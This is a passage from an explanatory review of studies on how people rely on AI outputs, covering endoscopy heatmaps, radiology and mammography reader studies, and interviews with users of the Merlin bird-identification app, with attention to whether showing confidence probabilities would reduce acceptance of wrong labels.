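The endoscopists did have an indirect sign of the AI's uncertainty, because its heatmap sometimes flickered. Of the changes that corrected an error, 82% followed a heatmap that stayed on screen for more than three seconds without a break, compared with 37.5% of the changes that introduced an error. So many of the harmful changes followed unstable output, perhaps because doctors didn't treat the flickering as a warning. But the same pattern would appear if the AI's errors simply flickered more often than its correct marks. Roser and colleagues suggest testing whether showing the AI's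 confidence changes how often doctors follow it.

### Wrong recommendations in breast screening and hospital use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. Doctors in a reader study, by contrast, know that their answers won't affect a patient, and they may work with an AI for only a few hours. The radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30% of its flags at first, but only 12% by the second year.

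The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have become less careful. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because they count agreement with both right and wrong flags. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but a few extra errors might not affect it.

On either explanation, the radiologists acted as if they had come to think the AI was more accurate, so showing them a low probability when the AI is likely to be wrong might prevent more errors than it would have at first. Laboratory studies that use an AI unfamiliar to participants could therefore underestimate this benefit. To measure it in a hospital, researchers would have to hide the probabilities from randomly chosen radiologists.

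The study also found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. A reader study with only a few doctors could therefore give quite different results depending on who took part.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment with six breast radiologists. Each read 200 examinations alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and then with the recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers secretly altered 30% of the recommendations by one step on a scale of how suspicious the images looked. According to the article, radiologists followed wrong advice more often than people in the field might like to admit.

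An error of one step is believable, so this design is closer to the case of ambiguous images than one that uses random wrong diagnoses. It also compares a recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus extra information, as a test of probabilities should. However, the extra information was a heatmap, not probabilities. The heatmaps also always came last, so any change in that round could come from the heatmaps or from reading the same examinations a third time.

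### How bird-watchers check an app

Everyday users can decide for themselves how much to check a label. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings and lists the species that match best. Most thought Merlin was right at least nine times out of ten and described it as trustworthy.

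They still didn't accept every identification. Some compared their photograph with Merlin's reference pictures, checking details such as bill shape. When the app identified a song, some looked for the bird to confirm it. Others considered whether the species was common in the area or asked more experienced birders. Four users disregarded identifications they couldn't confirm.

One user of the bird identification app Merlin said they trusted it more when a bird should be "relatively unambiguous". They were more sceptical about small brown birds such as female sparrows, which even ornithologists find hard to tell apart. Seeing an overconfident percentage could lead such a user to abandon this sensible caution.

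That caution depends on knowing which birds are hard to identify. Three users with little knowledge of birds said they couldn't judge how accurate Merlin was. One said it had been perfect as far as they could tell, but that they wouldn't know if it made a mistake. These users are the most likely to need a low probability as a warning, and they are also the least able to notice a misleadingly high one.

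People's caution may also depend on how serious a mistake would be. Users said they would always try Merlin on an ordinary outing, where a mistake matters little. When Kim and colleagues asked them whether they would recommend it to a vet who couldn't identify a sick bird, some said no because they doubted the app could recognise a bird that had puzzled both them and the vet.

Interviews can uncover habits that a researcher hadn't thought to test, such as checking a photograph against a song. They can't measure how often people accept wrong labels, especially if users never find out which labels were wrong. People can also be mistaken about what influences them, as some participants in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous phrases probably were. All 20 users were active, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up on Merlin after repeated errors. The interviews also couldn't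 show the effect of displaying probabilities, because they didn't compare versions of Merlin with and without them.

### Users who want to see probabilities

People often say they want more information about a model's confidence. The participants with machine learning experience in Heuer and Breiter's 2020 interviews preferred to see the probabilities. Their preference may not be typical, because they probably knew that the label with the highest probability can still be wrong, and a casual user might not know this. People may also like a display that has no detectable effect on which labels they accept, such as the bar graph in Ingram and colleagues' experiment.

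In its interviews with Merlin users, *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) also collected feedback on mock-ups of explanations for the app's identifications. Such feedback can help designers choose which displays to build and test, but it doesn't measure errors.

Users of iNaturalist, a website and app for recording and identifying wildlife, have debated whether it should display its confidence in the species it suggests. Their opinions about this design are based on an uneven view of its effects. A user who rejects a wrong species because of a low percentage may later confirm that they were right to doubt it, but one who accepts a wrong species because of a high percentage may never discover the error, and so would have no reason to complain.
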